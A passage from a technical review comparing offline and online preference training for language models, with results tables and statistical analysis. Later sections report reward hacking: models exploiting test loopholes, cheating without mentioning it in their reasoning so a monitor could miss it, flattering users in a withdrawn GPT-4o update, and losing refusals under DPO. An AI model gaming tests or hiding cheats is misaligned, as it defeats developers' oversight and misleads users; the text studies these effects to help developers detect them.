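A fixed dataset can also win because the alternative is worse, as when iterative DPO collapsed on the noisiest labels of Zhang and colleagues. If the gold reward model prefers y₁ with probability p and a share ε of the labels is flipped, the recorded label favours y₁ with probability

(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping 30% of labels shrinks every preference to 40% of its original strength, so an 80% preference becomes 62%. Flipping 45% shrinks every preference to 10% of its original strength, so an 80% preference becomes 53%. Detecting a preference one tenth as strong as reliably takes roughly 100 times as many pairs.

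The table gives the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but its lead shrank from 9.4 points to 5.3. RDPO, an offline loss that allows for a constant rate of flipped labels, scored 55.0%, about the same as iterative DPO, and DP3O did better than both.

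With 45% of the labels flipped, the first round alone left a policy that beat the starting model only 24% of the time. Choosing winners at random should have left the policy roughly unchanged, so the preference model must have systematically scored worse answers higher. The way iterative DPO selects pairs can magnify such an error. Suppose some accidental labels lead the preference model to give slightly higher scores to answers that open with a long apology, and one in ten of the policy's answers opens that way. If the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and the others score about equally, an apologetic answer wins for 57% of prompts. DPO treats each of these as a certain win, however small the difference in score. If training then raises the share of apologetic answers to 40%, one wins for 98% of prompts in the next round.

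A frozen preference model makes the same mistake in every round. In the stored pairs, by contrast, apologies would appear only slightly more often among the winners than among the losers, so offline DPO has little to amplify. Most of the damage came in the first round, after selection had happened only once, though later rounds compounded it. The numbers come from a single small setting, and at 45% neither method learned anything useful.

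### Humanline: stored responses with a moving reference

Liu and colleagues tried to match the quality of online training with stored responses by changing the loss. They start from prospect theory, an account in behavioural economics of how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that a model should train on responses as often as people would expect it to give them, and that on-policy samples come close to this. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of this kind of probability distortion. If their argument holds, a loss with the right distortion could use responses from any source.

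Their "humanline" versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO make two changes:

1. Every k steps, the software copies the policy into the reference model just before the policy's next update. With k = 1, the reference model is always one update behind.
2. For each token, it limits the ratio π/π_ref to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. A token outside these limits no longer affects the update.

When the reference model is only one update old, the log-ratios between the policy and the reference stay close to zero. Each pair's weight in the DPO loss therefore stays near one half instead of shrinking, so every pair keeps affecting training. The policy is also freer to move away from its starting point, as in the best PPO runs of Xu and colleagues.

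Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

All three gaps practically disappeared, and offline training with humanline GRPO ran more than six times as fast as online GRPO. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Part of online training's original advantage may therefore have come from reference model updates rather than fresh responses, because the online runs reset their reference model at the start of each round of generation, while the ordinary offline runs never did. The same difference complicated the mathematics comparison of Lanchantin and colleagues.

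Although the stored responses in these runs are called "off-policy", they were on-policy at the first step. The main text describes them as coming from different models, but an appendix identifies their source as a separate copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model the policy started from. A control with responses from Gemma 2 9B gave similar results (26.3% for humanline DPO), so the method doesn't depend on having the starting model's own responses.

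Offline training does depend on having suitable responses. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B with humanline DPO on responses from other models. After adjusting for length, it scored 56.3% with responses from Llama 3 8B and 67.5% with responses from Gemma 2 9B, compared with 66.5% for online DPO. Without the adjustment, online DPO was well ahead of the better offline run, at 74.2% against 61.4%. They also found that the quarter of the data least likely under the starting model, where the geometric mean probability of a token was below about 0.70, gave significantly worse results than the rest. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data should be close to the starting model.

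On mathematics, humanline GRPO sampling new data only every 64 steps solved 59.3% of test problems, the same as fully online GRPO. This is a semi-online result, because the policy generated its own training data throughout.

None of these experiments measured how people perceive a model's output, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume prospect theory applies to that perception. The improvement from a moving reference model is useful whether or not the theory is right.

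### OffSeeker: when each attempt costs money

Generating new responses is especially slow and expensive for research agents, which search the web and read pages over many steps before answering. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 50 training steps of GRPO on such an agent. Each training step took 20 to 30 minutes, and the searches cost about $350 in total. The researchers then trained OffSeeker, an agent built from Qwen3-8B, without any online reinforcement learning.

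Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 successful research sessions by proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. Because these pairs came from the model that DPO would train, this stage amounts to a single round of iterative DPO. The table compares the resulting model with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

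| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. The comparison shows that a good agent of this size does not require online training, but it can't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker, because the two agents learned from different tasks and demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues also quote results for another agent, WebSailor-v2, which gained 7 to 16 points on four benchmarks from online reinforcement learning. DPO added 1 to 4 points to OffSeeker, but WebSailor-v2 is a larger model, so this comparison is also only suggestive.

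Zhou and colleagues' table lists OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but that covers only searches during reinforcement learning, and producing the dataset also required searches. Their tasks took 11.2 tool calls on average, so 33,000 sessions would involve about 370,000 calls. If all of these were searches, they would cost about $370 at the price they use, before counting failed sessions or the fees for proprietary models. But other developers can reuse the fixed dataset without paying again.

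### Conditions that favour each setting

Developers can check most of the relevant conditions before committing to a long run.

| What to check | Favours a fixed dataset | Favours online training |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted judge compares stored answers with the model's own | The stored answers win | The model's own answers win |
| Accuracy of the available labeller on new answers | Close to chance | Clearly better than chance |
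| Probability of the stored answers under the starting model | Fairly high | Very low |
| Cost of generating and judging an answer | High | Low |

The conditions for a fixed dataset are hard to meet together, because answers much better than the model's own are often ones it would rarely write. Zephyr learned a great deal from stronger models' answers, but Tang and colleagues' offline policies learned little from the excellent answers of a highly trained policy. The most useful stored answers are probably better than the model's own but not too different from them, though no experiment here varied quality and distance independently.

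The better kind of data can also change during training. Zephyr did best by far when it trained first on fixed data and then on its own answers. A developer can decide when to switch by repeating the 2,000-prompt comparison after each round. It would be sensible to repeat it with a second judge as well, since PairRM and GPT-4 disagreed about Zephyr.

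## What unwanted effects does each setting bring out?

Win rates and test scores can rise while training changes a model in unwanted ways. Offline training tends to shift probability towards responses that nobody has judged, while online training tends to steer the model towards responses that its labeller overrates. Either can also make the model lose abilities, although reinforcement learning on the model's own responses seems to do this less than supervised training.

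### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss improves whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one, even if both become less likely. Tang and colleagues saw preferred responses become less likely in all their runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and reports it even with a single prompt and one-word answers.

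A simplified model shows how this can happen. After reading the prompt, a language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. Suppose each vector is a single number for how strongly the word expresses agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The labeller prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their numbers is −1 − (−2) = 1, which is positive, so the DPO update moves the state towards agreement. When the state moves by 1, each word's score changes by the word's own number, so the score for "Yes" rises by 1, while the scores for "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2.

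| | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (not in the data) | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.69 |
| State moved by 1 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% | 0.64 |
| State moved by 2 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 0.60 |

The loss improves at each step, yet the model eventually gives the opposite of the preferred answer. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so most of their meaning cancels, and what remains points towards "Yes". In a real model, the vectors have thousands of coordinates and training also changes the vectors themselves, which helps the preferred word, so the outcome varies.

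Razin and colleagues gave small models a statement to agree or disagree with, and ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that became more likely. This displacement of the preferred word can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" became more likely.

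For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair. If a is the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred response, and b the same sum over the rejected one, their score is

CHES = a · b − ‖a‖²

Pairs with a high score contribute most to displacement. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, displacement caused its refusal rate on a safety benchmark to fall from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised term that keeps the preferred response likely.

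That remedy seems to keep preferred responses from becoming less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used a DPO variant with such a term, the implied reward of preferred responses stayed within about 0.07 of zero, while that of rejected ones fell to −14.2. However, the paper has no run without the term for comparison, and preventing a drop in the preferred response's probability doesn't determine which other responses become more likely.

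### Where the lost probability goes

One unwanted effect is the "squeezing effect", which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses to explain why nearly all the responses it tracked lost probability under DPO. When an update lowers the score of a rejected response, it raises the score of each other response in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely response gains the most.

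Suppose four responses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last is the rejected one. A gradient step of size 1 to lower its log-probability changes them to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected response loses less than one percentage point, but the most likely response gains about ten, mostly from the two in the middle. If the preferred response is one of those two, the upward half of the DPO update has to overcome this loss. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it usually is late in training.

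Little in offline training stops preferred responses from losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. With a modified loss, whose penalty grows as a preferred response becomes less likely, the share was 4.21%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses also lost probability in held-out pairs, which were not used for training.

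A falling likelihood is not a fault in itself, however. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Averaged over such samples,

average of log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model, so the policy can't change without making the preferred responses less likely on average. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that as these likelihoods fell, win rates first rose and only later dropped. A developer can't tell from the likelihoods alone which phase a run is in.

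### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They used a summarisation dataset, Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, three offline losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty strengths, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

All three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) showed the familiar rise and then fall in win rate as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the largest models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline didn't come from repeating the same pairs. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO and SLiC, and larger models were less prone to it than smaller ones. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic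 in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well as the formula.

Response length accounted for some of the damage. The 1-billion-parameter model's implied rewards followed response length much more closely than the larger models' did. But penalising length did not remove the over-optimisation, so the policies must also have been exploiting other features.

Later work looked for the cause in the way offline losses restrain the policy. Let m be the margin, the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. For small margins,

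L_DPO ≈ average of ( log 2 − βm/2 + β²m²/8 )

The middle term widens the margin and the squared term limits it, but both average only over stored pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesises that this is why offline methods over-optimise more readily. Its remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to reweight data from one source to represent another. HyPO addresses the same weakness by measuring the KL divergence on new samples. Tang and colleagues found humps in online training too, so better regularisation can at most address the part of the problem specific to offline data.

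### Online training as a search for the labeller's mistakes

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the developers did not intend. Online training is good at finding such ways, because it repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The labeller scores them, and overrates any that happen to exploit a flaw in its judgment.
3. The update makes the overrated responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.

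Suppose one program in 1,000 passes its tests by a trick. In a GRPO group of eight where the other seven programs fail, the program that uses the trick scores 1 against an average of 0.125, so its advantage is +0.875. If each round of training doubles the odds of the trick, about half of all programs use it after ten rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy representing the trick as cheating.

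Offline training is exposed only to the labelling errors already in its dataset. If the labels favour a trick, the policy can learn it and even exaggerate it, but no labeller will reward a new trick that the policy finds during training. If the policy drifts towards bad responses that nobody has judged, the labeller's mistakes don't lead it there.

Rewarding one quality can increase a harm that the labeller isn't checking for. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), training a model with GRPO on a general preference dataset made its answers much longer, and its answers to harmful requests became more detailed.

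### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that it trains model updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and that the April update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much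 on short-term feedback".

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings therefore plausibly contributed, but we can't tell from this account how much.

Before release, the update generally did well in evaluations on prepared sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also used in training, so it shared their bias towards flattery. Offline training on the same ratings could also have taught the model to flatter, because the bias was already in the data, but reinforcement learning let the model try out kinds of flattery that no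 rated answer contained.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking in its production reinforcement learning environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise the finding and repeat the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic first taught its models about possible cheats, through the prompt or synthetic documents, and then trained them on programming tasks. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to programming. Training on the documents alone did not increase misbehaviour, so the increase came with reinforcement learning.

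Outsiders could not tell whether this would hold for other models, because Anthropic's training recipe and model weights are private. Golechha and colleagues built programming tasks with three known loopholes, then used a variant of GRPO to train two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on these tasks. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use the loopholes anyway, at most strengths of the KL penalty.

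In the other version, the models first learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. This knowledge alone hardly increased cheating. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models cheated reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo result fits the picture of online training as a search.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The overall misalignment score for the Olmo models that had learned from documents ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and most of it came from one test, "frame colleague", where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo clearly misbehaved more than its control, but the result for the 7-billion-parameter model was less certain because its control had drifted towards misbehaviour too. Unlike Anthropic, they found that training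 on the documents alone raised the misalignment score of the two largest models. Their experiments support the claim that reward hacking arises readily, but only partly support the claim that it spreads into other behaviour.

A stronger KL penalty, a common safeguard, also made the larger Olmo more likely to work on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submit a cheat without mentioning it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss the cheat.

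### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training on a new task can damage a model's earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for both methods and no KL penalty in GRPO. They measured its earlier abilities on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming. Because the results of a single run depend on its settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new skill and the earlier abilities. As the new skill improved, the earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

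Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task.

The image task also suggests why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. The network is given a handwritten digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, it might initially output "4" 50% of the time, "2" 20%, "0" 10% and an odd digit the remaining 20%. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, which has a KL divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, from the starting distribution. Supervised labels that are always "0" are just as correct, but their KL divergence from the starting distribution is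 log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtering always gives the closest fully correct distribution, and that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest one the model can represent. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the image task (93%). They then trained a network on supervised labels computed to minimise the divergence. It forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the data rather than the algorithm itself.

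In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely, on four Llama and Qwen models. They measured each model's accuracy on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks, including two safety datasets. In the supervised runs below, the model imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

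| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
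| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused far less forgetting in every row. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data nearly eliminated it. Somewhat stale responses may therefore be good enough for limiting forgetting, as they may be for quality.

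The link between KL divergence and forgetting held up less well. Across the two smaller models, the three tasks and the three training methods, the correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised training on instructions moved the 1-billion-parameter Llama by 61 nats and lowered its scores on other tasks by 26.2 points. Supervised training on arithmetic moved it by 1,255 nats and lowered its scores on other tasks by 24.2 points.

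Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a model that retained more after reinforcement learning despite a larger KL divergence. But this does not directly test the proposal, because they measured the divergence on the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

### What this implies for offline DPO

These experiments compare supervised training with reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about offline DPO, which also learns from rejected responses and has a reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues included one offline preference loss, SimPO, in their chemistry experiment. The model trained with SimPO forgot roughly as much as the one given supervised training, while a model trained by reinforcement learning without wrong answers retained roughly as much as one trained with GRPO.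 This suggests that sampling responses from the current policy does more to limit forgetting than including negative examples. But SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model, and both its correct and its incorrect answers came from outside the policy.

Developers who use DPO itself report milder effects. *Thomson* (2026), on a project that keeps updating existing models, describes DPO as much more robust to forgetting than plain supervised training, which quickly damaged general ability even with older data mixed in. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a DPO stage lowered the average on six benchmarks by 0.008, compared with 0.063 for the further pretraining before it. Half of the data in that DPO stage were general preference pairs, which probably helped. None of these experiments compared forgetting under offline and online DPO on the same pairs, so the size of any difference is unknown.

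Online training can also forget its own progress. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. For each test problem they recorded the best success rate the model had reached so far. The average improvement then splits into two parts:

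net gain = best gain reached − part of it since lost

On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, training in the original order gained 15.6 points and lost 7.9, for a net gain of 7.7, while training in shuffled order gained 14.0 and lost 3.6, for a net gain of 10.4. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 51.9% in the original order and 59.4% when shuffled. The original order lost more of its gains in all six settings, although in two of them it still had the higher final success rate. Shen and colleagues also reduced the forgetting without shuffling, by mixing in earlier successes. In preference training, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found that shuffling an online run's data made the policy worse. The two studies use different training losses and measures, so both results can be right.

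### What a safety test can miss

A developer who tests an offline run only on preference pairs may see a falling loss and good accuracy while the model refuses fewer unsafe requests. To catch this, the test has to include the model's own answers. Even then, a good result is weak evidence of how the same model would behave under online training. If a model cheats once in 10,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 answers will contain no cheating. An online run that samples 100,000 answers will include about ten cases, and if the labeller rewards them, the model will cheat more often.

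An online run that shows no cheating can also mislead, because the policy may not have found the loophole. The GPT-OSS models seemed safe after learning from documents, but they cheated when the prompt described the loopholes. Testers can therefore point out known loopholes to the model, repeat the run with different random seeds, and use an evaluator that doesn't share the labeller's biases. Average scores can mislead too, since they can rise while the model loses particular abilities, including the ability to refuse requests.

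Online sampling can also hide a weakness in the loss. If the loss shifts the model from refusals to harmful answers, the labeller soon sees those answers and further training reverses the shift. Training on stored pairs doesn't correct the shift in this way, so a developer who moves from online to offline training should measure refusals again.

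## If a method works in both settings, how general is it?

Researchers who introduce an alignment method often test it offline first and then add an online experiment. Higher scores in both are only limited evidence that the method is adaptable or universal, because the two experiments usually share a starting model, a judge and a benchmark, and differ in little except where the responses come from. A method that only changes the choice of pairs can usually run in both settings without being especially general, because the DPO loss, as Lanchantin and colleagues note, doesn't depend on how the responses were produced.

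### What each pattern of results supports

In the table, a gain means a higher score than a baseline method trained in the same setting.

| Gain over the baseline | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Offline only | The method gets more out of stored pairs, or repairs a fault that fresh responses already repair | That it corrects errors found only in the model's own output |
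| Online only | The method makes good use of fresh responses, or of a judge's scores for them | That it needs fresh responses, because the stored ones may have been unsuitable |
| Both | The method is not tied to one source of responses, for this model, judge and task | That it works with other models, judges or tasks, or keeps working as the policy moves further |
| Neither | Any gain is too small for this test to detect | That the method has no effect |

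Zhao and colleagues describe the risk behind the first row. Training on curated responses can improve how the model ranks those responses but do little to reduce mistakes that arise only when the model continues its own text.

Gains in both settings are also weak evidence of adaptability unless the method keeps its lead over the baseline for several rounds while the policy changes.

### PUGC: one round or three

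Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, make preference data from ordinary web text, such as reviews and forum posts. Their method, PUGC, has four steps:

1. A language model writes a question that a given text might answer, and drops the question if the text contains too little information.
2. The policy writes several answers to the question.
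3. A judge, Prometheus 2 with 7 billion parameters, scores the answers and uses the original text as a reference.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair for DPO.

With 60,000 texts and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model, PUGC reached a length-adjusted win rate of 35.93% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 26.56% for the baseline. The baseline also applied DPO to the model's own answers and used the same judge, but its 60,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback and the judge had no reference texts. For the online version, Tan and colleagues split PUGC's questions into three parts and had the latest model answer one part before each round.

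| | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| PUGC offline, all questions at once | 35.93% | 33.05% | 1,705 |
| PUGC online, round 1 | 30.85% | 28.62% | 1,821 |
| PUGC online, round 2 | 34.07% | 35.48% | 2,200 |
| PUGC online, round 3 | 37.51% | 42.31% | 2,587 |

The starting model generated the answers for the offline run too, so the experiment compares one large round of training with three small ones.

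After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate was 1.58 points above the offline result. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counts as a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for such scores. This gives 1.8 points at 50% and 1.7 points for each of the two PUGC results. The length adjustment makes the formula approximate, but Liu and colleagues report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points on the same benchmark. The standard error of a difference between models A and B is

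SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. Without the last term, the error is 2.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for PUGC's online advantage runs from −3.1 to 6.3 points.

A paired comparison includes that term, which reduces the error of the difference because models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that on many benchmarks the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of one score, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. With that ρ, the interval would run from −1.8 to 4.9. A difference of 1.58 points would reach the usual 5% threshold only if ρ were above about 0.89. So the result is no evidence that three online rounds beat one offline round, but it doesn't establish that they are equal.

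These intervals may still be too narrow. They leave out the variation between training runs, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

The gain in raw win rate is clearer, at 9.3 points, or almost four times the unpaired standard error, but online training also made answers 52% longer. Most of the apparent advantage disappears after adjusting for length.

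A larger problem for any claim about both settings is that the online table has no baseline trained in rounds. PUGC led the UltraFeedback baseline by 9.4 points offline, but its online lead is unknown because that baseline might have gained just as much from three rounds of training.

In other experiments by Tan and colleagues, PUGC beat the corresponding UltraFeedback baseline with two starting models and two losses, by 2.0 to 9.4 points. But when they replaced Prometheus as the judge with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked near the top of a benchmark for reward models, the win rate was only 16.12%, about the same as the starting model's. They suggest that Prometheus does better because its training included reference answers. PUGC also scored below the starting model on school mathematics and coding. Its performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task, which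 comparing offline and online training could not have shown.

### ComPO: new responses without new judgments

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "online" differently. Its method, ComPO, is meant for preference pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. Training on such pairs with DPO can make the preferred response less likely. ComPO instead tries small changes to the weights of the model's output layer in well over a thousand random directions. It checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combines the results into a single update.

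In online ComPO, the stored pairs and their old labels still determine the direction of every update. The policy also writes new responses, but nobody judges them. They serve to estimate d, the average log-ratio per token between the policy and the reference model, which sets the size of the update:

step size = γ / ( 1 + c × max(d − d₀, 0) )

Here γ is the normal step size, d₀ is a threshold and c sets how sharply the step shrinks when d exceeds d₀. If c is 10 and d exceeds the threshold by 0.1, the step is half its normal size. HyPO also uses unjudged samples to limit how far the policy moves. Neither method is online in the sense of learning from judgments of new responses.

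The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.28% | 11.72% | 38.30% |
| DPO, then offline ComPO | 16.20% | 12.35% | 40.00% |
| With the brake | 17.43% | 12.70% | 42.07% |
| With the brake and replay | 18.57% | 13.05% | 42.55% |

The brake helped all three models, by 0.35 to 2.07 points. At these levels, a single score has a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.7 points. A paired test could be much more precise, because ComPO changes only a small part of the network and the models being compared may do well on nearly the same prompts. But the table gives only single win rates, which aren't enough to run one. Replay, which returns to stored pairs that recently produced an update, could run without any new responses, so its share of the gain isn't evidence about online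 sampling.

The comparison also lacks a DPO baseline that uses the same new samples, for instance through a KL penalty. Another useful control would be ComPO with a smaller constant step. If that version did equally well, the new responses would have provided no benefit beyond ordinary tuning.

One of the offline gains is smaller when ComPO's runs are averaged. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the main comparison gives ComPO 26.17% and DPO 24.14%, a lead of 2.03 points. A later table shows that 26.17% was the best of five runs, with a mean of 25.02% and a standard deviation of 0.91. The mean is only 0.88 points above DPO's single result. The best of five runs is usually a little over one standard deviation above their mean, so reporting it can more than double a small gain.

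ComPO's two settings thus test whether an estimate of drift improves an offline method, but not whether ComPO's way of comparing nearby models would work on freshly judged responses. The evidence across models is broader, since ComPO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all ten reported combinations of a starting model with DPO or SimPO, although Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped from 14.4% to 10.5% on Arena-Hard.

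### Measuring the gain in each setting

Generality is easier to judge with a baseline in both settings. This takes four training runs and gives three numbers:

G_off = offline score of the method − offline score of the baseline

G_on = online score of the method − online score of the baseline

D = G_on − G_off

If D is near zero and both gains are positive, the method helps about equally in both settings. If the four models answer the same prompts, an experimenter can calculate D for every prompt and divide the standard deviation of these values by √n to get the standard error. With only published averages and independent errors in the two gains, the approximation is

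SE(D) = √( SE(G_off)² + SE(G_on)² )

In an invented example with 805 prompts, the baseline scores 40% offline and 50% online, and the new method scores 45% and 53%. The gains are 5 and 3 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, each has a standard error of about 1.75, so the offline gain is statistically clear and the online gain is not. But D is −2 with a standard error of 2.5, so the two gains could easily be equal, and the results don't show that the method works only offline. The experimenter would need about 9,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

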